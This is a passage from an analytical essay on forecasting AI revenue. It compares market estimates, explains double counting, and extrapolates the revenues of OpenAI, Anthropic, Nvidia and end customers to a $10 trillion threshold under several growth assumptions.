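Forecasters can also use the totals that market research firms publish. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for 2025, the largest of which is 40 times the smallest.

| Source | Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | US businesses' spending on generative AI |
| *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* | $100 billion to $135 billion | AI run rates of 68 companies worldwide, without chip sales |
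| IDC | $307 billion | Businesses' spending on AI software, services and related hardware worldwide |
| Gartner | $1,479 billion | All of the above, plus phones, computers, servers and chips |

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies and estimated the national total from their answers. IDC, a market research firm, bases its estimate on suppliers' market shares and surveys of sales channels. Its estimate also includes older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts demand or detects fraud. IDC publishes a separate figure of $318 billion for AI infrastructure, and adding it to the $307 billion would count some hardware twice.

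Gartner (2025), another market research firm, uses the widest definition. IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* breaks down the total, which includes $298 billion for smartphones and $90 billion for personal computers with AI features. A $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter counts for the full $1,200. Generative AI models account for only $14.2 billion of the total, less than 1%.

Double counting explains little of the fortyfold difference. Gartner lists $209 billion of AI chips separately from $268 billion of AI servers, although a server's price normally includes its chips. Even if all those chips were also inside servers, phones or computers on the list, removing them would lower the total by only 14%. Most of the difference comes from what each firm counts as AI, which buyers it includes, and where those buyers live.

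#### From one total to another

*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* tries to get from Gartner's figure to Menlo's in steps. It first removes devices, server hardware, and services and software outside IDC's definition. This should bring the total down to $307 billion, but the listed deductions add up to $1,089 billion, which is $82 billion too little to reach that total. It then removes resellers' margins, consulting work and other items to reach $123 billion, the midpoint of its own range. The last steps remove figures that come from neither filings nor dollar amounts given on earnings calls, then sales outside the US and older kinds of AI. The paper acknowledges that its close match with Menlo's figure is partly a coincidence.

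The effect of double counting is clearer in the $123 billion figure. The companies' AI sales total about $386 billion before any deductions, and removing chips alone lowers this to $131 billion. The remaining adjustments include subtracting $11 billion from Microsoft's AI revenue for sales that OpenAI also records, and $7 billion from Amazon's for sales that Anthropic also records. The $7 billion is an assumption, since neither company publishes the figure.

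The deduction for Microsoft looks too small. If OpenAI supplies about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, as Bloomberg estimates, it accounts for about $26 billion of the $37 billion run rate. Much of that is payment for computing, which OpenAI covers partly with its customers' money. Investors also pay for some of OpenAI's computing, so subtracting the whole $26 billion would deduct too much. The correct deduction is probably between the current one and $26 billion, so the $123 billion still seems to count some customers' money twice.

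#### Gartner's 2026 figures

Gartner (2026) forecast in January that AI spending would reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, and in May it raised the forecast to $2.59 trillion, up 47% from 2025. That total exceeds the $2 trillion threshold that Greenblatt's reasoning implied for automating remote work, but it doesn't mean that AI has automated remote work. More than half of the spending is on infrastructure, which includes devices and counts both the servers that cloud companies buy and the AI computing they rent out.

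Gartner also revised its estimate of AI spending in 2025. The table in Communicate Online's *AI spending projected to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026* puts it at $1.76 trillion, 19% more than Gartner estimated in September 2025, and uses different categories. A forecaster who takes 2025 from the older table and 2026 from the newer one gets growth of 1.76x a year instead of 1.47x. The revision alone shortens the projected time to a tenfold increase from 6.0 years to 4.1.

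Even with consistent figures, the total is a poor guide to developers' growth. Gartner's figure for AI models roughly doubles in 2026, to $32.6 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic together booked $45.3 billion in the second and third quarters alone. Gartner may, however, count chatbots and coding tools as software rather than models.

### When double counting changes the growth factor

Let *d* be the sum of all firms' sales divided by what final customers pay. In the coding-tool example, *d* is 1.9. If customers' payments grow by a factor *g* in a year, the sum of sales grows by

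*g* × (*d* next year / *d* this year)

If *d* stays the same, the double counting affects only the starting level. At 3x annual growth, starting from $190 instead of $100 brings the date forward by seven months. The error disappears if the threshold includes the same double counting.

If *d* changes, the growth factor is wrong too. Mergers and new products can change *d* even when customers' spending stays the same. Suppose customers spend $100 on coding tools one year and $300 the next, by which time half of them have switched to a tool that the model developer sells directly. The developer still pays 30% of its customers' spending to the cloud provider. The $150 spent on independent tools produces $285 of recorded sales, and the $150 spent on the developer's tool produces $195. Total recorded sales grow from $190 to $480, or about 2.5x, while customers' spending triples. Extrapolating the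 2.5x growth instead of the 3x growth would make a hundredfold increase take about nine months longer.

This is already happening to some extent, as OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their own coding tools and are building their own data centers. Changes in how companies finance data centers have the opposite effect. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, and writes that these companies are increasingly leasing data centers. When a cloud company leases a building instead of owning it, the rent becomes another company's sales, and *d* rises.

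For the three layers that Exponential View measures, *d* seems to have changed little. If every dollar the hosts received had first passed through an application company and a developer, *d* would have been 2.86 in early 2024 and 2.75 in early 2026, based on the layers' shares at those dates. That decline would have lowered the apparent growth of the summed sales by only 2% a year. The true values of *d* must be lower, because many customers buy directly from developers or clouds, and *d* could have changed more if the share of direct purchases changed.

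Chips have a much larger effect because their sales depend on expected growth. The next table adds chip purchases to customer revenue in the model from the previous section.

| Year | Customer revenue | Customer revenue plus chips | *d* | Growth in customer revenue | Growth in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $30 billion | $96 billion | 3.2 | 3x | 3x |
| 3 | $90 billion | $198 billion | 2.2 | 3x | 2.1x |
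| 4 | $180 billion | $306 billion | 1.7 | 2x | 1.5x |
| 5 | $270 billion | $378 billion | 1.4 | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 6 | $324 billion | $454 billion | 1.4 | 1.2x | 1.2x |

In year 3, the sum grows only 2.1x while customer revenue triples. The 2.1x is close to customer revenue's growth in the following year because the model's cloud companies predict demand perfectly. If they overestimated demand, they would buy more chips, and the sum would make growth look faster just before it slowed.

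When chips are included, *d* appears to be falling, because customers' payments have recently been tripling each year while Nvidia's sales have roughly doubled. If both trends continued for another year from the first quarter of 2026, customers' payments would rise from $30 billion a quarter to $90 billion, and chip sales from about $97 billion to $193 billion. Their sum would grow 2.2x. The sum therefore starts more than four times too high, which makes the forecast date earlier, and grows too slowly, which makes it later. If a forecaster extends the sum and customers' payments at constant rates, the sum reaches $2 trillion a year ten months before customers' payments do. For thresholds above about $26 trillion, the sum gives the later date.

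## How many years the choice moves the date

To compare the series fairly, the calculations here extrapolate each one to the same amount, $10 trillion a year. This threshold is arbitrary, not an estimate of what AGI would earn. It is the upper end of Larsen's range and about 8% of last year's world output. Each extrapolation starts on the day the run rate applies to or, for an annualized quarter, at the quarter's midpoint.

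### Dates for $10 trillion

Each row of the table uses one growth factor and varies only the starting revenue. The 6x for Anthropic is the middle of the AI Futures Project's median estimates. The three factors for OpenAI and Anthropic combined include their growth in 2025 (4.7x) and early 2026 (7.5x).

| Series | Yearly growth | Mid-2026 revenue | Date | Newest revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
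| Anthropic | 10x | $65 billion | October 2028 | $81 billion | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 6x | $65 billion | May 2029 | $81 billion | July 2029 |
| OpenAI | 3x | $40 billion | August 2031 | $50 billion | September 2031 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 7.5x | $105 billion | November 2028 | $131 billion | December 2028 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 4.7x | $105 billion | July 2029 | $131 billion | August 2029 |
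| OpenAI and Anthropic | 3x | $105 billion | September 2030 | $131 billion | October 2030 |
| End-customer revenue, without China | 3.3x | $175 billion | November 2029 | No newer figure | |
| Nvidia | 2.06x | $385 billion | December 2030 | $463 billion | December 2030 |
| AI GDP, US only | 2.45x | $251 billion (2025) | August 2029 | No newer figure | |

The earliest and latest dates are almost three years apart with either set of figures. Using the newest revenue figures moves no date by more than two months, but it makes all the developers' dates later because their revenue grew more slowly in the autumn than these factors imply.

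The newest figure for OpenAI is $50 billion at the end of November, reported by the Wall Street Journal. Reuters could not verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Extrapolating from the same amount at the end of September instead makes OpenAI's date two months earlier.

The date extrapolated from Nvidia's revenue hardly depends on which products the forecaster includes. Nvidia reports data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the latest quarter, up 110% in a year, and extrapolating that revenue alone also gives December 2030.

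AI GDP is the least comparable row because it covers only one country and counts training and free use. For the US, $10 trillion would be about a third of the current economy. Korinek and McKelvey also use chip sales to estimate worldwide spending on AI computing, which grew 3.9x in 2024 and 2.7x in 2025. If AI GDP grew 2.7x a year from the same $251 billion, its date would be four months earlier. A worldwide series would also start from a higher level.

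The table's rows for Anthropic at 10x and for OpenAI and Anthropic combined at 4.7x can't both be right. Anthropic alone reaches $10 trillion in December 2028, eight months before the combined total does, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If combined revenue grows 4.7x a year until August 2029, Anthropic's can average at most 5.6x, even if OpenAI's falls to zero. A forecaster who expects 10x for Anthropic also has to raise the growth factor for the total.

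The order of the rows also depends on the revenue threshold. Nvidia would reach $1 trillion in October 2027, before Anthropic at 10x (December 2027) and the two developers combined at 4.7x (February 2028).

### Starting level and growth factor

Nvidia starts with more revenue than the developers, which makes its forecast date earlier, but it grows more slowly, which makes the date later. A forecaster can measure each effect by changing one number at a time.

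OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $131 billion would reach $10 trillion in 2.8 years if it grew 4.7x a year. Nvidia's annualized revenue would have been about $513 billion by the end of October if it kept growing at 2.06x a year after its latest quarter. Switching to Nvidia's starting level cuts the wait to 1.9 years, and switching to its growth rate as well raises it to 4.1. If the growth rate is switched first, the wait rises to 6.0 years, and the higher starting level then cuts it to 4.1.

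Nvidia's higher revenue level therefore makes the date 0.9 years earlier in one order and 1.9 in the other, because the same head start equals more years of growth when growth is slow. Averaged over the two orders, the higher level makes the date 1.4 years earlier and slower growth makes it 2.7 years later. The next table repeats this calculation for each series, using the newest revenue and bringing older figures forward to the end of October 2026. Each series is compared with OpenAI and Anthropic combined at 4.7x.

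| Series | Effect of the level | Effect of the growth factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at 10x | 3 months later | 12 months earlier | 9 months earlier |
| OpenAI at 3x | 9 months later | 15 months later | 24 months later |
| End-customer revenue at 3.3x | 6 months earlier | 9 months later | 3 months later |
| Nvidia at 2.06x | 17 months earlier | 32 months later | 16 months later |
| AI GDP at 2.45x | 19 months earlier | 19 months later | None |

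The months in the Nvidia row don't add up exactly because of rounding. Growth matters more than the level in every row except AI GDP's, where the two effects cancel. AI GDP and the developers' revenue both give August 2029, though the first measures US production and the second worldwide sales. A different yardstick would give them different dates, so a forecaster who saw only these two dates might wrongly take them as confirming each other.

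### The period used to measure growth

A series' growth factor depends on which months the forecaster uses to calculate it. In the next table, every extrapolation starts from the newest revenue, and only those months vary. The latest quarter's growth is the rise from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, compounded over a year. Nvidia's quarters end a few weeks later, so its figure uses the rise from the quarter ending in July to the one ending in October.

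| Series | Latest quarter | Latest year | Longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6x: December 2029 | 12x: October 2028 | 11x since the start of 2025: November 2028 |
| OpenAI | 5.0x: March 2030 | 3x: September 2031 | 3x since the end of 2023: September 2031 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 4.8x: August 2029 | 5.5x: May 2029 | 4.3x since the start of 2024: October 2029 |
| Nvidia | 2.1x: October 2030 | 2.03x: January 2031 | 1.8x over two years: November 2031 |

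Extrapolating from a year of growth puts the dates nearly three years apart. Extrapolating from the latest quarter's growth puts them only a little over one year apart, mostly because Anthropic and OpenAI grew at almost the same rate over that period. Part of the apparent difference between the two companies therefore comes from the period over which growth is measured.

But one quarter is weak evidence about the next five years. OpenAI's run rate reportedly stayed flat in October and November, so extrapolating from those two months would imply that the company never reaches $10 trillion.

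Choosing a different period from which to extrapolate the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic can move the date by almost three years, about as much as choosing among the series in the first table. The fastest recent pace, 7.5x in the first part of 2026, leads to December 2028, and the slowest, 2.4x from the end of July to the end of October, leads to October 2031. If the forecaster accepts only periods of a full year, the range narrows to 15 months, from May 2029 (5.5x over the past year) to August 2030 (3.1x in 2024).

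The two series that appear steadiest, the end-customer estimate and AI GDP, leave less choice of growth rate only because there are fewer data. The end-customer estimate has one growth rate, and AI GDP has two that are almost identical.

### Thresholds that fit each series

These dates are all inconsistent with the same-scope rule, because they all use a $10 trillion threshold, whether the revenue belongs to a single developer, a whole industry or a chip maker. Suppose the milestone is that final customers outside China pay $10 trillion a year for AI. The threshold for each narrower series is then the part of that $10 trillion its companies would receive.

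The simplest way to set a threshold for each revenue series is to use today's proportions. Anthropic receives 37% of end-customer revenue, so if the threshold for all end-customer revenue is $10 trillion, Anthropic's would be $3.7 trillion. Nvidia's annualized sales were 2.2 times end-customer revenue in mid-2026, so its threshold would be $22 trillion.

The forecaster can instead guess what share of customer spending each company will receive when the milestone is reached. The last column of the table assumes a fifth for each developer and a fifth for Nvidia. Larsen guesses that the leader would have between a tenth and a fifth of the market, so a fifth is plausible for one developer but generous for two. All the dates use mid-2026 revenue.

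| Series | $10 trillion for all | Today's proportions | Assumed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at 10x | October 2028 | $3.7 trillion: May 2028 | $2 trillion: January 2028 |
| OpenAI at 3x | August 2031 | $2.3 trillion: April 2030 | $2 trillion: March 2030 |
| Both at 4.7x | July 2029 | $6 trillion: March 2029 | $4 trillion: December 2028 |
| End-customer revenue at 3.3x | November 2029 | $10 trillion: November 2029 | $10 trillion: November 2029 |
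| Nvidia at 2.06x | December 2030 | $22 trillion: January 2032 | $2 trillion: September 2028 |
| Earliest to latest | 2.9 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |

Using today's proportions widens the spread. Every series then has to grow by the same factor, 57, so its date depends only on how fast it grows, not on its starting level. Nvidia no longer has a head start to offset its slow growth.

Today's proportions also can't last if the growth factors are right. If Anthropic's revenue grew 10x a year and end-customer revenue grew 3.3x, Anthropic's would be larger within a year, even though its customers are part of the end-customer total. If the forecaster instead calculated each company's future proportion from the growth factors, every series would give the same date by construction. All the disagreement about growth would then be in the thresholds, and agreement among the dates would not be evidence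 for the forecast.

The assumed proportions narrow the spread to about two years, but they add a guess that can move the date more than the choice of series does. Changing Nvidia's threshold from $22 trillion to $2 trillion moves its date by more than three years. The main adjustment for AI GDP is geographic. If the US produced half of the world's AI output, the AI GDP threshold would be $5 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and the date would be nine months earlier.

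### A test on past data

A forecaster can test these methods by extrapolating as if it were the start of 2025. OpenAI's run rate was then $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was $1 billion, and their combined run rate had grown 3.1x in 2024. The table extends those figures by 19 months, to the end of July 2026. For Nvidia, it starts from the quarter ending in October 2024 and uses 1.9x, the growth factor that Erdil's dates implied in April 2025.

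| Method | Forecast | Reported | Error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic together at 3.1x | $39 billion | $105 billion | 10 to 11 months late |
| OpenAI at 3x plus Anthropic at 10x | $70 billion | $105 billion | 3 months late |
| Nvidia at 1.9x | $431 billion | $385 billion | 2 months early |

The timing error is how much earlier or later the forecast reaches the reported revenue than the developers actually did. Extrapolating the two developers' revenues separately was much more accurate than extrapolating their total, though both forecasts were too low. The separate forecasts were $38 billion for Anthropic, against a reported $65 billion, and $31 billion for OpenAI, against more than $40 billion.

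Extrapolating from the start of 2025, total revenue growing at 3.1x would have reached $10 trillion in mid-2031, while extending the two companies separately would have given the end of 2028. Projections of the developers' total from the newest revenue, using growth measured over a full year, now give dates between those two.

A forecaster at the time would have had less convenient figures. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?* (2025) gives OpenAI's full-year 2024 revenue as $3.7 billion, next to Anthropic's run rate of nearly $1 billion. The sum is $4.7 billion instead of $6.5 billion, and extending it at 3.1x yields only $28 billion for July 2026.

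Extrapolating from a short period could give an accurate forecast or a poor one, depending on the months chosen. By the same account, Anthropic's run rate reached $2 billion at the end of March 2025 and $3 billion in May. Extending its growth from December to May would have predicted $65 billion for the end of July 2026, exactly the figure reported. Extending its growth from December to March would have predicted $81 billion.

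The method overestimated Anthropic's run rate when the company's growth slowed. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) reports a run rate of $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion two months later. Extending that growth rate gives $106 billion for the end of October, 30% more than the actual $81 billion.

Investors made similar mistakes. The Free Press Journal cites a Financial Times report that they expected Anthropic's revenue (evidently its run rate) to reach between $100 billion and $120 billion by the end of 2026. PYMNTS reports that they cut their forecasts to about $74 billion after the third quarter. Anthropic had already passed that figure by the end of October.

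Nineteen months of data show that fast-growing developers don't always slow down when expected, and that looking only at a total can miss a company that is about to dominate it. But the period is too short to rank the methods. On a log scale, the rise from $6.5 billion to $105 billion is less than two fifths of the way to $10 trillion, and it included the boom in coding agents. If Anthropic had slowed to 3x in 2025, the two companies would have earned $37 billion by July 2026. The forecast from their total, $39 billion, would have been nearly right, while forecasting each company separately would have given almost twice the correct figure.

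Starting the test a year earlier reverses the error. Extending either OpenAI's revenue or the total at 10x a year, roughly OpenAI's growth rate in 2023, would have predicted about $20 billion for the start of 2025, three times the actual $6.5 billion.

### When growth slows

Assuming constant growth favors the series with the highest growth factor, but Anthropic apparently expects much slower growth. The Free Press Journal reports a projection of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. Anthropic will book about $54 billion in 2026 if its October run rate holds for the whole fourth quarter, so the projection implies growth of about 1.9x a year. At that rate, Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in spring 2034, more than five years later than at 10x a year. The projection is not necessarily Anthropic's best guess, because the company is about to sell shares and may prefer a target it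 can beat.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding agent and other products is close to saturation. The number of large customers can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. Ehsan reports that the number paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, and two more years at that pace would bring it to almost two million. Revenue can still grow if existing customers spend more.

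A slowdown can change which series gives the earliest date. Suppose no series can grow more than 5x in the year from October 2026, 3x in the next year, 2x in the third, 1.5x in the fourth and 1.25x a year from then on. After the first year, these limits follow the path You and Bye describe for a maturing technology company. A series already growing more slowly than the limit keeps its own growth rate.

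| Series | October 2026 | After one year | After two years | After four years | Reaches $10 trillion | At constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-customer revenue | $260 billion (projected) | $860 billion | $2.6 trillion | $7.7 trillion | End of 2031 | November 2029 |
| Nvidia | $513 billion (projected) | $1.1 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $6.5 trillion | September 2032 | December 2030 |
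| OpenAI and Anthropic | $131 billion | $616 billion | $1.8 trillion | $5.5 trillion | June 2033 | August 2029 |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | $405 billion | $1.2 trillion | $3.6 trillion | May 2035 | December 2028 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $150 billion | $450 billion | $1.4 trillion | October 2039 | September 2031 |

Anthropic falls from first place to fourth, and Nvidia rises from fourth to second. The earliest and latest dates are almost eight years apart instead of less than three. When every series is held to the same growth limit, one that starts behind can't catch up. Doubling the starting revenue moves the date 3.1 years earlier if revenue grows 1.25x a year, compared with 0.3 years if it grows 10x a year.

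The example assumes that the same limits apply to a developer, a chip maker and a whole industry. Nvidia's sales would probably fall as soon as its customers expected slower growth, so its date could be later than the one in the table. The ranking at constant growth depends just as much on an assumption, and a forecaster who expects any slowdown should recalculate every series before deciding which is the early case.

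### Combining and reporting the dates

An average of the dates is not clearly more reliable than any one of them, because the series depend on the same companies and their errors are therefore not independent. Anthropic supplies 62% of the two developers' revenue, the two developers supply about 60% of the end-customer estimate, and their need for computing drives part of Nvidia's sales. If Anthropic grows less than expected, revenue in every series will be lower than expected too.

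Suppose four series each give a date with a typical error of 1.5 years. If the errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical error in half, to 0.75 years. If every pair of errors has a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together, the typical error of the average is

1.5 × √((1 + 3*ρ*) / 4)

If the correlation is 0.8, this is 1.4 years, so the average is hardly better than one series. The 0.8 is illustrative, because a few years of data can't establish the true correlation.

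A forecaster does better to choose one main series whose scope fits the milestone and use the others to check it. For a milestone about what the world pays for AI, the main series is end-customer revenue, even though the estimate is unaudited. The developers' total comes out more often and can show whether growth has changed since the last estimate. Nvidia's accounts can show whether anyone is building enough capacity. When two series conflict, as Anthropic at 10x and the total at 4.7x do, the forecaster has to change one of the assumptions instead of averaging the dates.

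A forecaster who still wants to combine several scenarios should give the probability of reaching the threshold by given years, or a median date. An average date can't be calculated if revenue never reaches the threshold in one of the scenarios. OpenAI's revenue has been flat for two months, so such a scenario should get at least some weight.

A published forecast should specify the series, the companies and countries it covers, the threshold, the period used to measure growth, and the kind of revenue figure used. According to Ehsan, Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. The result can include money from customers who Anthropic later finds have broken its rules, and no outsider has verified it. Annualizing the third quarter's booked revenue gives $68 billion instead of $81 billion. But the $68 billion figure is for mid-August,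 and 10x growth from then gives a date of October 2028, only two months before the date from the October run rate. Readers can reconcile the two dates only if the forecaster states the basis and date of each figure.

A complete forecast might read as follows. In June 2026, end customers outside China were spending about $175 billion a year on generative AI, according to an unaudited estimate. If this spending keeps growing at 35% a quarter, the latest rate in that estimate, it will reach $10 trillion a year in November 2029. Other revenue series, also extrapolated at constant growth, reach the same threshold between December 2028 and September 2031. If growth slows as it has at maturing technology companies, end-customer revenue reaches the threshold at the end of 2031 or later.

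The forecaster should also publish the revenue expected a year ahead, because nobody can check a date in 2029 before then. By the end of October 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic together would be earning $393 billion a year at 3x growth and $616 billion at 4.7x. Anthropic alone would be earning $810 billion at 10x. These figures are too far apart for accounting differences to explain a miss.
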